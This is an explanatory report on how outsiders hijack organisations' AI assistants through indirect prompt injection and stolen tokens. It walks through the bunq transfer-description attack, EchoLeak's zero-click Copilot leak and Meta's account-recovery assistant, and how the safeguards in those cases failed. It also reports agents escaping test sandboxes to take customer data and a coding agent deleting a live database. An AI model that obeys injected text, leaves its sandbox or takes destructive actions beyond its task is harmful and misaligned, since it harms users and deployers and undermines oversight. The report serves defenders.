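# Hijacked AI assistants: how intruders misuse an organisation's own AI system, and why this is hard to detect

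## What is an organisation's AI assistant, and whose authority does it use?

An organisation's AI assistant is software, built on a large language model, that the organisation runs for its staff or customers. Such assistants can search internal files, read customer records, send messages and change accounts because the organisation has connected them to the relevant systems. Hijacking an assistant means gaining control of what it does or, more broadly, of the access it has. The deployer is the organisation that uses the assistant and grants it access, and the vendor is the company that supplies or hosts it.

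A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a system that is built around a model and keeps track of earlier steps, plans a series of actions and carries them out through outside tools. Most of the assistants relevant to this report are agents in that sense, and official guidance usually calls them agents.

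Nobody seems to have a good independent count of how many organisations have connected an assistant to their own systems. The nearest figure comes from a 2025 survey of 1,993 organisations by the consultancy McKinsey, cited in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026). The survey found that 88% had adopted AI and nearly two-thirds were still experimenting or running pilots. Because it counted AI use of any kind, at most 88% of those organisations had a connected assistant in 2025, and the share was probably well below that.

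### One request, step by step

Suppose an office manager asks her company's AI assistant when the cleaning contract ends, and asks it to put a reminder in her calendar a month before. She has already signed in, so the assistant receives her identity along with her request.

Before the model runs, ordinary program code assembles a prompt, the text the model will work on. The prompt starts with the deployer's standing instructions, which someone in the company wrote once for every conversation, such as to answer from company documents, keep to office matters and give no legal advice. Descriptions of the available tools come next, followed by the manager's question. The code also searches the company's files and adds whatever looks relevant, such as three clauses of the contract and two emails from the cleaning firm. Microsoft calls this step "grounding" in its account of 365 Copilot, the assistant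 inside Word, Outlook and its other office programs. Someone outside the company wrote the two emails. They are harmless, and an assistant that could not read such material would be of little use.

The model then produces more text, which may be an answer or a request in a fixed format to use a tool, for example to create a calendar event with a given date and title. The model cannot access the calendar itself. The surrounding code reads the request, calls the calendar system, presents a credential and adds the calendar's confirmation to the prompt, and the model runs again on the longer text. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop and notes that the code may fetch tools and data for the model several times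 within one request. Here one fetch is enough, and the manager receives the contract's end date and a line about the reminder.

Each step leaves records. The manager's chat history holds her question and the reply, and in Copilot she can delete both. The company has its own audit log, a record of who or what accessed a system, when, and what they did. For Copilot, Microsoft's log records the user, the time, the program she was working in, any plugins, the name and version of the model, and an identifier for each message. It also has an entry for every file or email the assistant opened, with the item's sensitivity label, whether the assistant read or changed it, whether the attempt succeeded, and whether a detector found an outsider's instructions in it. The calendar system will normally keep its own log. But for assistants that companies build themselves in Copilot Studio, Microsoft puts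 only an identifier for the conversation in the audit log, without the text.

### Integrations, permissions and access tokens

An integration is a connection that lets the assistant use another system, such as the calendar. Programmers can write each integration by hand or use the Model Context Protocol, a common format that lets an assistant list the tools and data a service offers and then use them.

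A permission is a specific thing the assistant may read or do through an integration. Reading the office manager's calendar is one permission and writing to it is another. Reading everybody's calendar is a much larger one, and it is easy to grant because it saves trouble later. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives two examples of overly broad permissions: a calendar bot that can access all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

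The credential the code presented to the calendar is an access token, a stored digital key that lets software use an account without asking for a password each time. Typically, the manager signs in to the calendar service once and agrees to a list of permissions. The service then issues a token to the assistant's software, which attaches it to every later call. The usual standard for this is OAuth, which the Model Context Protocol also uses.

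Many of these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, points out that a long-lived bearer token contains no proof that the party presenting it is the one that should have it, and that people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. API keys, a simpler credential, are worse in one respect, because they tend to open a whole service with no list of permissions attached. Safer tokens expire when the job ends, or work only alongside a secret that the rightful holder keeps. But a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype running, and many prototypes stay in service.

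An intruder who copies the assistant's token can use the calendar without going near the model at all.

### Whose rights the token carries

What a token opens depends on whose rights it stands for, and here deployers have three common arrangements to choose from.

The assistant can act with the rights of whoever is using it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can open only what the signed-in user has permission to open. For agents that companies build on its platform, Microsoft says the user signs in, the application passes her token along, and a service exchanges it for a new token that carries both the agent's identity and her delegated permissions. An intern and a finance director who ask the same question may then rightly get different answers. The assistant's access is only as restricted as the company's existing file permissions, which may be loose. In a cruder version, the user gives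 the assistant her password or runs it on her own computer under her own account. NIST objects to both, because the assistant can then impersonate her and nobody can say with confidence afterwards which of the two acted.

Some tasks run with no user present, such as watching network logs overnight or performing scheduled maintenance. For these, an assistant can have its own identity and permissions, and obtain tokens directly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to have a distinct identity with its own keys. The log then shows which assistant acted, and the deployer can shut that assistant out without locking out a person. However, no user's rights limit what the assistant can reach, so someone has to restrict its permissions by hand, for a job whose steps are hard to list in advance. Booth and colleagues include this problem among their open questions. Microsoft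 advises against giving the assistant an ordinary employee account instead, because sign-in rules and threat detection designed for people work badly on software.

The loosest arrangement is one shared account with wide rights. For example, an employee builds an assistant, connects it to the customer database with her own login, and publishes it to the department. Everyone who uses the assistant then has her access to the database, whatever their own rights, and all their requests reach it under her account. Microsoft describes this pattern in Copilot Studio and lets administrators forbid it. If they do, every tool call needs a live user who has signed in, so Microsoft warns that assistants that run on a schedule or in the background will fail. This is probably a good part of the reason shared credentials survive.

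### The confused deputy

A program with legitimate authority becomes a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a loss that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed, and does not say whether the person responsible meant any harm.

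Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. A customer could name a file for the compiler to write debugging notes in. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and kept them in a file in its own system directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing file. One user entered the billing file's name as the place for the debugging notes. The user had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

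The mistake is surprisingly hard to locate, and Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse to write into other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more. The code that wrote the notes was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler got its licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, its licence and the rights of the user who started it, with "no way to keep them apart".

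Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities. This complicated the system, and some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for her own output file, but she could not give it one for the billing file because she would never have had one.

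Much like the compiler, an assistant holds permissions from the deployer and takes requests from users who may have fewer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with an invented case. A company gives an update agent broad write access so that it can install patches. Someone outside the IT group asks the agent to install a routine patch and also to clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions cover both.

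Who can exploit this depends on whose rights the assistant uses. With a shared account, every user is in the same position as Tymshare's customer. If the assistant instead uses the office manager's own rights, she gains no access by asking it for something, since she could have done the same thing by hand. But her prompt also contained two emails from the cleaning firm. If text in an email can steer the assistant, whoever wrote the email can use her rights.

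### One stream of text

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an outsider's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so the outsider doesn't need access to the assistant. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it.

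The title compares injection with an older attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the customer's entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. A language model offers no such separation. It receives the standing instructions, the manager's question, the contract clauses and the emails as one stream of text, and all it does is predict the next fragment. (Engineers call these fragments tokens too, but they are unrelated to access tokens.) A deployer can label the emails as data, but the label is more text in the same stream. Training a model to put instructions ahead of anything in the data makes injection harder, though David C doubts that anyone will ever rule it out.

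This is why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could fix the compiler by tying each right to the file it was meant for. Better token handling does something similar for an assistant and is well worth having, but the model still cannot reliably separate what its deployer wrote from what a stranger wrote. Identity checks do not catch the problem either. Weng and colleagues describe a workflow in which the member of staff and the permission are both genuine, but the action still serves somebody else.

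### Who controls what

The vendor controls the model, its training and usually the hosting. It also decides which events the logs can record. The deployer writes the standing instructions, chooses the integrations, grants the permissions and picks the identity arrangement. It may also have to pay for some audit records. Microsoft includes records for its own assistants in the standard service, but charges by volume for records of other companies' AI applications and keeps those for 180 days. Users control much less. They choose what to ask, consent to connections, and approve actions when the assistant has to stop for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need that approval.

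Outsiders have no formal role in this arrangement, but they control the wording of the emails they send to the company, and some of that wording ends up in the assistant's prompt.

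## How does hijacking an assistant differ from using AI to write an attack?

An outsider whose words reach an assistant's prompt may be able to direct the assistant. Hijacking an assistant in this way differs from using AI to prepare an attack, though news reports often blur the two. For example, The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group* uses the word "hijacked" for what a state-sponsored group did in 2025 with Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The group used Claude directly and lied to it about the purpose of the work, so it did not need to take over anyone else's assistant.

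Four situations are worth keeping apart:

- An attacker asks a chatbot to write something, such as malicious code or a phishing message (one that tricks the reader into giving up a password or money), and then uses it by hand.
- An attacker runs AI agents of their own, which look for weaknesses, break in and copy data.
- An outsider takes control of an assistant that the victim runs.
- An assistant or agent does harm although no attacker is directing it.

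Only taking over the victim's assistant counts as hijacking. In the narrow sense, this means controlling what the assistant does, while the broad sense also includes controlling its access. If a line in the cleaning firm's email led the office manager's assistant to forward the contract to a stranger, that would be narrow hijacking, because someone else would be controlling what the assistant did. An intruder who uses a copy of the assistant's calendar token has hijacked it only in the broad sense, since the model never runs. In 2025, intruders did something similar to companies that used Drift, a sales chatbot, by stealing its tokens. An investigator should check what the assistant read if someone steered it, or who used the token if someone stole it.

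The table compares the three situations that involve an attacker.

| | A chatbot writes the attack | The attacker runs agents | An outsider hijacks the victim's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose AI account? | The attacker's | Usually the attacker's, sometimes a stolen one | The deployer's |
| Where does the authority come from? | Nowhere yet: the attacker still has to trick someone or break in | Stolen passwords and flaws in the victim's systems | Permissions the deployer granted |
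| What can the victim observe? | The finished message or program | Scans, logins and commands from outside | Its own assistant, or its assistant's token, doing permitted things |
| Who holds the evidence? | The AI provider has the conversation, the victim has the result | The AI provider and the attacker's servers, with traces in the victim's logs | The deployer, the vendor and the connected services |
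| Who can stop it? | The AI provider, or whoever blocks the message | The AI provider, the companies hosting the attacker's servers, or the victim | The deployer, with the vendor's help |

### Attackers with their own AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes real crimes of both kinds. In one, a criminal used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thinks the seller could not have got the core parts working without Claude. A company that one of the buyers attacked would have found a malicious program on its computers, but probably little sign that a model had helped to write it. Anthropic banned the account used to develop the ransomware, but a ban does not stop criminals from using copies they have already bought.

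In the other case, the attacker also used AI to carry out much of the break-in. The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for ways in, collected login details, helped penetrate networks and chose which data to copy. It also worked out how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. Anthropic banned these accounts as well, built an automated screening tool for similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

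Anthropic's report on the state-sponsored group, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), came out three months later. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group tried to get into about 30 organisations, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently. The group had deceived Claude by claiming to be a cybersecurity firm testing defences. Deceiving a model in this way gets round its safety training but gives no access to anybody's files, so Claude still had to break in.

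Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted this way of working. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so they are a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, received its first notification of a data breach in which an AI agent had reportedly carried out the attack. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, published on 14 September, the agent looked for weaknesses, logged in and searched inside the application until it found a flaw. It then changed personal data and accessed invoices. This account came from the affected organisation, and the agency had not yet analysed it. The agency distinguishes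 such attacks from criminals' established use of models to write phishing messages and translate fraudulent campaigns, because an agent can take a goal, plan the steps and change course according to what it finds.

A bigger case came to light because the attacker was careless. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Gambit recovered the server the attacker worked from. Gambit found from the server's logs that one operator was running three open-source agent programs on models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator started 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies, including a major US airline. The operator typed 1,951 prompts in all, which Gambit says was only a few per target. A completed scan of a target cost about $25 on average.

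No single victim could have pieced this together, because each had at most traces of one break-in. The attacker's server held the prompts, the stolen cards and the list of targets. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes another real case that became public through an exposed attacker server, in which agents had breached three payment processors and taken 737,793 cards. Published cases probably over-represent attackers who leave their servers exposed, and attacks by more careful intruders may look quite different.

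### Whose account could the provider close?

An attacker who asks a chatbot for ransomware or runs agents on a commercial model is the AI provider's customer. The provider can read the requests, decide that they break its rules and close the account. It can do this without any action from the victim, who may not yet know about the attack.

This works less well in practice than it sounds. The operator in Gambit's case reached all the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models from a single account. If Anthropic had cut the operator off, the operator could still have used the DeepSeek and Z.ai models. OpenRouter could have closed the account, but an attacker can open another, or download a model and run it on rented machines, where no provider can ban them. Blocking the attacker's servers has similar limits. InternetUA's Ukrainian news article *Хакер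 за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) reports that Gambit worked with the internet company Cloudflare and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation to block the servers, and that the operator kept setting up new ones.

The account may also belong to somebody innocent. In one of the real intrusions in its 2026 report, Anthropic found that criminals had stolen a company's key for using AI models and spent roughly three weeks using it to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The industry calls this kind of theft "LLM-jacking" (Arghire, 2026, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*). It is more like running one's own agents than hijacking an assistant, because the thief uses a model at another company's expense, but the key alone does not open the files and customer records that the company's assistant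 can reach. The sensible response for the provider is to cancel the key and warn its owner, since simply banning the account would punish the victim.

With a hijacked assistant, this problem exists from the start. The deployer owns the account and chose the permissions, and nearly all the requests come from its own staff or customers. If the vendor closed the account, everyone at the company would lose the assistant, while the outsider, who never had an account with the vendor, would lose very little. The vendor can still help by changing how the assistant handles outside text, or by telling the deployer that something looks wrong. But only the deployer knows whether it wanted the assistant to send a particular contract to a particular address.

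### The same message by email and by assistant

A controlled test on the assistant of bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers, shows the difference clearly. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how their security company, Blue41, used a bank transfer of €0.02 to make the assistant deliver a phishing message. Blue41 reported the problem to bunq, and the two companies discussed possible fixes and checked that the chosen ones worked.

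Blue41 sent the two cents with text meant for the model in the transfer's description field, which the sender fills in. The account holder then asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions. The assistant fetched the transaction records, including the new transfer, and the model treated the sender's text as an instruction. Its reply contained what looked like a genuine request from the bank to log in again. Bunq's existing filters against such text did not stop it.

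A fraudster who sends the same request by email needs the customer's address, has to imitate the bank, and has to get the email past a spam filter. A wary customer can also check who sent it. In the bunq test, the fraudulent message appeared in the bank's own app and came from the bank's own assistant, so checking the sender would have confirmed that it came from the bank. Banks often tell customers who are unsure about an email to ignore its links and open the app instead. This is good advice for emails, but in the bunq test it would have taken the customer straight to the fraudulent message.

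The assistant also had the customer's list of payments in its prompt, so it could mention one in its message. To mention last Tuesday's payment to a garage in an email, a fraudster would first have to find out about it. Because the assistant's reply goes to the customer, the fraudster can use private records without ever seeing them. Vissers and Van hamme consider this one of the main reasons such a message is more believable than ordinary phishing.

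By hijacking the assistant in the app, the fraudster gains the bank's trusted channel and the customer's data. Both come from the bank's decision to connect a model to its transaction records. The advantage has little to do with wording, because a chatbot could write the email just as fluently as the bank's assistant wrote its reply.

The test also fits the earlier description of a confused deputy. Anyone may send a customer two cents with a note attached, but the sender has no authority to speak to the customer in the bank's name. The assistant does, and in the test it used that authority on the sender's behalf. The demonstration produced only a misleading message, which a customer would still have had to believe and act on. An assistant that could make payments would have posed a greater risk.

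The two attacks also leave evidence in different places. With a phishing email, the customer or the mail company has the message, and the bank may hear of it only when someone complains. In the bunq case, the bank has the transfer, its description and the account that sent it, as well as the assistant's reply if the bank keeps a copy. A bank that knows where to look should find it easier to reconstruct what happened than it would after an email fraud.

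### Harm with no attacker directing it

On 2 November 2026, WorkOS, a company that supplies sign-in software to other businesses, announced that someone had gained access to an internal tool used by its sales staff. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reported signs of an AI framework built for offensive security work and discussed "the rise of agentic attacks". This was a natural reading of the evidence WorkOS had.

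Then a security researcher got in touch. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the researcher had been measuring an AI agent's hacking ability when the agent escaped from its test environment. It found the sales tool and copied customers' contact details, account histories and summaries of sales calls. The researcher had not meant it to touch WorkOS and told the company that the data was now deleted. WorkOS and an outside forensics firm found that the researcher's timestamps and request details matched the company's logs. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), neither side had publicly explained how the agent got out.

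This was a real intrusion involving customer data, although nobody was attacking WorkOS. The match with the logs confirms whose agent it was, but the evidence that the escape was an accident is still mainly the researcher's word. WorkOS could tell from its logs which records the agent took and when, but not what anyone had intended.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had a similar difficulty in July 2026, when an agent escaped from a safety evaluation and broke into the platform's systems. HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing* reports that Hugging Face knew an autonomous system was responsible but did not know at first that it was OpenAI's.

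A company's own agent can also do this sort of damage. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent* describes a case at PocketOS, a startup whose founder had a coding agent doing routine work in a test environment. The agent found a credential that didn't match and, while trying to fix the problem, used an access token to delete the live database and its backups in nine seconds. By the founder's account, no outsider was involved and the agent acted on its own initiative. If a stranger's text had prompted the deletion, the hosting company's record might have looked exactly the same, with a valid token and a command to delete. To tell the two apart, someone would have to check what the agent had read beforehand.

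### An intruder who logs in as an employee

Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose an intruder signs in with the office manager's password and asks the company's assistant to find every contract with a penalty clause. An outsider is now directing the victim's assistant from the victim's account, but it isn't obvious whether this counts as hijacking.

In the narrow sense, the assistant probably hasn't been hijacked. It is obeying its user, as the deployer wanted, but the sign-in let in the wrong person. In the bunq test, the sign-in was fine and the model treated a stranger's text as an instruction. In a token theft, a connected service accepts a key from someone who copied it. Fixing one of these three failures does little for the others. Here the company should reset the manager's password and end her open sessions; cleaning up the documents the assistant reads would not help.

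Whether this is hijacking in the broad sense depends on whose access rights the assistant uses. If it uses the manager's, the intruder could have opened the same contracts by hand. The assistant will find them much faster, which may matter a lot to someone who doesn't know the company's files, but the usual name, "account takeover", describes the case well enough. If the assistant runs on a shared account with wide rights, the intruder may reach contracts that the manager's password would not open. This is hijacking in the broad sense, because the intruder controls the assistant's own access.

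The intruder could also move from one to the other in a single session, for example by typing something that makes the assistant disregard the deployer's standing instructions. The assistant is then doing what the deployer ruled out for every user, so the case becomes narrow hijacking too. Working out which of these things happened matters more than the label, because the company may need to repair the assistant as well as reset a password.

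### Is this all just misuse of access?

A sceptic could say that these distinctions make too much of the AI, because security teams have dealt for decades with people or software having access they shouldn't have. A fair amount of evidence supports this view. WorkOS lists four gaps behind its incident: an internal tool open to the internet, a predictable credential, no limit on the rate of requests, and weak monitoring. A patient amateur could have exploited all of them. A commentator in Security Magazine writes that the agent in the PocketOS deletion had been given keys meant for a highly privileged user, and calls this "a clear failure of identity management". The Spanish agency takes a similar view of attackers' agents. Markovic (2026) writes in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* that the agency expects AI to make known techniques faster and more adaptable,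 and that it still advises organisations to hold less data, limit access and fix known flaws.

The sceptic is mostly right about attackers' own agents. They work faster than earlier attacks did, but defenders already know the remedies. The same is true of much broad hijacking, because a stolen token poses the same problem whether it came from an assistant or from other software.

Narrow hijacking is harder to fit into this picture. In the bunq test, the customer was allowed to see the transactions, the assistant was allowed to read them for the customer, and the sender was allowed to write a note on a transfer. An ordinary access review covers who can read the description field, and would have found no problem there. It doesn't usually cover who can write in the field and whether a model will later read it. One of the repairs Blue41 discussed with the bank, keeping such fields away from the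 assistant when it doesn't need them, is an application of the old rule of granting as little access as possible. But the bank would first have to recognise that a two-cent transfer could contain instructions, and the old rule doesn't cover that.

The clean-up also differs. After an ordinary misuse of access, the company finds the account responsible and shuts it. In the bunq case, shutting the sender's bank account would leave the sender's text in the customer's transaction history, where the assistant could read it again the next time the customer asked about recent payments.

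## How can messages and documents turn an assistant against its owner?

In the bunq test, the text from the two-cent transfer reached the model because a customer asked about recent payments and the assistant fetched them. Many companies also let the public talk to an assistant directly, for example to track a parcel or recover a lost password. An outsider can then ask it for something it should refuse.

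On this direct route, the outsider is the user, so the deployer has to decide what a stranger may get by asking. On the indirect route, a member of staff or a customer makes an ordinary request, and the assistant reads something that contains the outsider's instructions. Attackers used the direct route against Instagram accounts in 2026, and researchers demonstrated the indirect route against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025.

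### Instagram's recovery assistant

In March 2026, Meta began rolling out an AI support assistant on its platforms Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2026). It typically answered in under five seconds and, if the user wanted, could report a scam, change privacy settings, update a profile or reset a password for them. Some of these actions worked only on Facebook at first. Meta had also started offering the assistant to people who could not log in, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

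People who cannot log in are difficult for any support desk to help. The office manager who asked about the cleaning contract had already signed in, so her company's assistant could act only with her rights. Someone who has lost a password has no session and hasn't proven who they are, so the assistant has to act on the company's authority, and some other check has to confirm that the account belongs to the person asking.

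Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an account recovery tool that would email a password reset link to any address a user gave. The system should have rejected addresses that did not match the one on the account. Because it did not, people could reset the passwords of accounts they did not own and, in many cases, log in.

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) says the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, 44 days later. The flaw may be older, since *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that hackers' messages on the chat service Telegram described it as several months old. Instructions for exploiting it were spreading on Telegram by the day Meta says it found the problem, so publicity may have alerted the company.

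Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, reported that the intruders briefly put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also boasted of taking short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. In an ordinary account, they could have read direct messages, contact details and the owner's date of birth, though Meta said it did not know what, if anything, they had looked at.

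Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people. That figure is closer to a maximum, as SecurityWeek explains, though some reports treated it as a minimum. Meta counted accounts where someone had reset the password through the tool, the owner had not switched on two-factor authentication, and an intruder had probably logged in. Some of those logins may have been the real owners recovering their own accounts.

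Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it helped. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported that hackers could request a reset even on a protected account, while the hackers told their followers that the method failed on such accounts. Both can be true if, as Meta says, an intruder who had reset the password could log in only when two-factor authentication was off. The owner of a protected account might still have found the password changed, and Meta's count of 20,225 does not include such people.

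Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attack, removed the faulty code and cancelled every reset link issued through it. It then required all potentially affected accounts to pass a security check before anyone could use them, and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. A spokesman announced on 1 June that the problem was fixed, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* noted reports of attacks after that announcement. Some of these attacks may have happened before the announcement but been discovered later.

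### Did anyone hijack the model?

Most press accounts say hackers talked a chatbot into giving them access. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story. A threat researcher told Krebs on Security that AI bots, like human support staff, are eager to help and can be persuaded or tricked. But Meta wrote in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in "a separate code path" for the system's failure to verify the address. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, describes a tricked chatbot and prints Meta's explanation a few lines later.

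If the press version is right, the model was supposed to judge whether the request was proper, and the hackers got it to judge wrongly. That would be hijacking in the narrow sense, because an outsider would have changed what the assistant did. In Meta's version, the model did its job, which was to collect an address and pass on the request. Ordinary program code was supposed to check that the address matched the one on file, and that check failed, so a web form without AI would have sent the link to the same wrong person.

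The published evidence fits Meta's version better. In the video that 404 Media describes, the hacker asks for the change in a few plain words. Apart from the false claim to own the account, the message contains nothing designed to confuse a model. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, thought the case hardly qualified. Willison (2026) blamed Meta for connecting a chatbot to a process that could hand over an account in a single exchange.

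It is also hard to see how the model could have done better with only the conversation to go on. An owner who has changed email provider and a thief who wants the account would type much the same sentence. Making the model harder to persuade would not help it tell them apart, because the information that distinguishes them is in Meta's records. Either the model needed a strict instruction to refuse every new address, or something outside the model had to do the checking.

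Some doubt remains, because Meta's letter does not describe the assistant's standing instructions. If they told the model to accept only the address on file and it passed on a new one anyway, then the model failed first and the code did not catch the error. Meta also has an interest in defining "the tool" narrowly, whereas to someone locked out of an account, the chatbot and the code behind it are one product. Either version is a hijacking in the broad sense, since outsiders were able to use the assistant's power to reset passwords. Meta's version is close to the long-known "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who has none.

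The two versions also call for different repairs. The security expert Bruce Schneier accepted the press version. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, Schneier (2026) argued that Meta had probably blocked one tactic, that many others remained that nobody can block as a class, and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this work. His argument is strong if the chatbot was persuaded. But if the fault was in the comparison between two email addresses, repairing it would stop the request however it was worded.

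But the comparison helps only people who can still open their old mailbox. Those who have lost that too need support most, and they need exactly what the hackers asked for, a link to a new address. To help them, a company has to find some other proof of identity, and it will be tempted to let the assistant decide what counts as proof. If it did, Schneier's objection would apply in full.

### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot read

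The EchoLeak weakness let an outsider extract a company's internal information from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Researchers at the security company Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a peer-reviewed case study, reconstructs the attack largely from Aim Security's published findings.

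The outsider in this case had no account at the target company and could not ask Copilot questions. But Copilot could read the emails and files available to the employee using it, and anything it gathered from them to answer a question was at risk. The demonstration targeted the most sensitive details in that gathered material.

Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open an attachment or follow a link. It did depend on the employee asking Copilot a question that brought up the outsider's email, but she could do that without doing anything careless or unusual. When she asked about a project, Copilot would search her mailbox and files for relevant material and retrieve the email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions in the email and put internal details in its answer. The software that displayed the answer then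 automatically contacted an outside server and sent it those details.

Microsoft had anticipated parts of this, and safeguards of three kinds failed in turn:

- a classifier, a program that scores incoming text for signs of injected instructions
- a filter that removes links to outside websites from Copilot's answers
- a browser rule that limits which servers the page may contact

The filter and the browser rule are conventional software, so engineers can find and fix bugs in either. The classifier's task is harder because it must recognise a harmful instruction in what looks like normal business correspondence, which is itself full of instructions. Reddy and Gujral also criticise the design that all three were protecting, which put an email from a stranger into the same prompt as confidential files.

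Microsoft began fixing the flaw in April 2025 and finished in May, working on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published the flaw on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. The changes reportedly included an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. That option restores a boundary but makes the assistant less useful. With such a setting on, the office manager's assistant could not have read the cleaning firm's emails.

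The study's title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked on a commercial product in daily use. Only researchers are known to have carried it out, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone else did. Victims would have seen no sign of a leak, so a lack of customer complaints would be only weak evidence that no leak occurred. Microsoft runs the servers, so it was better placed than its customers to look for signs of a leak.

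### How common are injected instructions?

Researchers can measure this far more easily on the public web than in private mailboxes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injected instructions. They checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387.

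Most of these were not attempts to take over anybody's assistant. In the web archive, site operators had written about 80% of them for their own sites, usually to target the automated programs that copy web content. The largest group, nearly 8,900, was meant to spoil the AI's output, mostly through demands for nonsense. Over 4,000 were requests that AI systems not reuse personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,000 were meant to reveal which visitors were bots. Some 1,500 were meant to improve a reputation, including 48 that promoted a job candidate. Only 13, on ten websites, were meant to extract secrets or a system's standing instructions, mainly from customer support assistants.

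The practice is well established. About two-thirds of the pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injected instruction at that time. The practice also seems to be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

Their count is a minimum, because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages. The bigger limitation for an employer is that they searched a web archive, which doesn't contain the email, support tickets and shared documents that make up a great deal of what an organisation's assistant reads. An attacker who wants one company's files has little reason to put instructions on a public page and wait for its assistant to read them.

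There is some evidence of this in email, though so far no count of such emails. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described real phishing emails that contained hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as a lure for the human reader. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the message Barracuda analysed looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment. If the recipient ignored the message, the hidden text could lead the assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary. In another example, an invoice email contained instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task about a supplier's new payment details.

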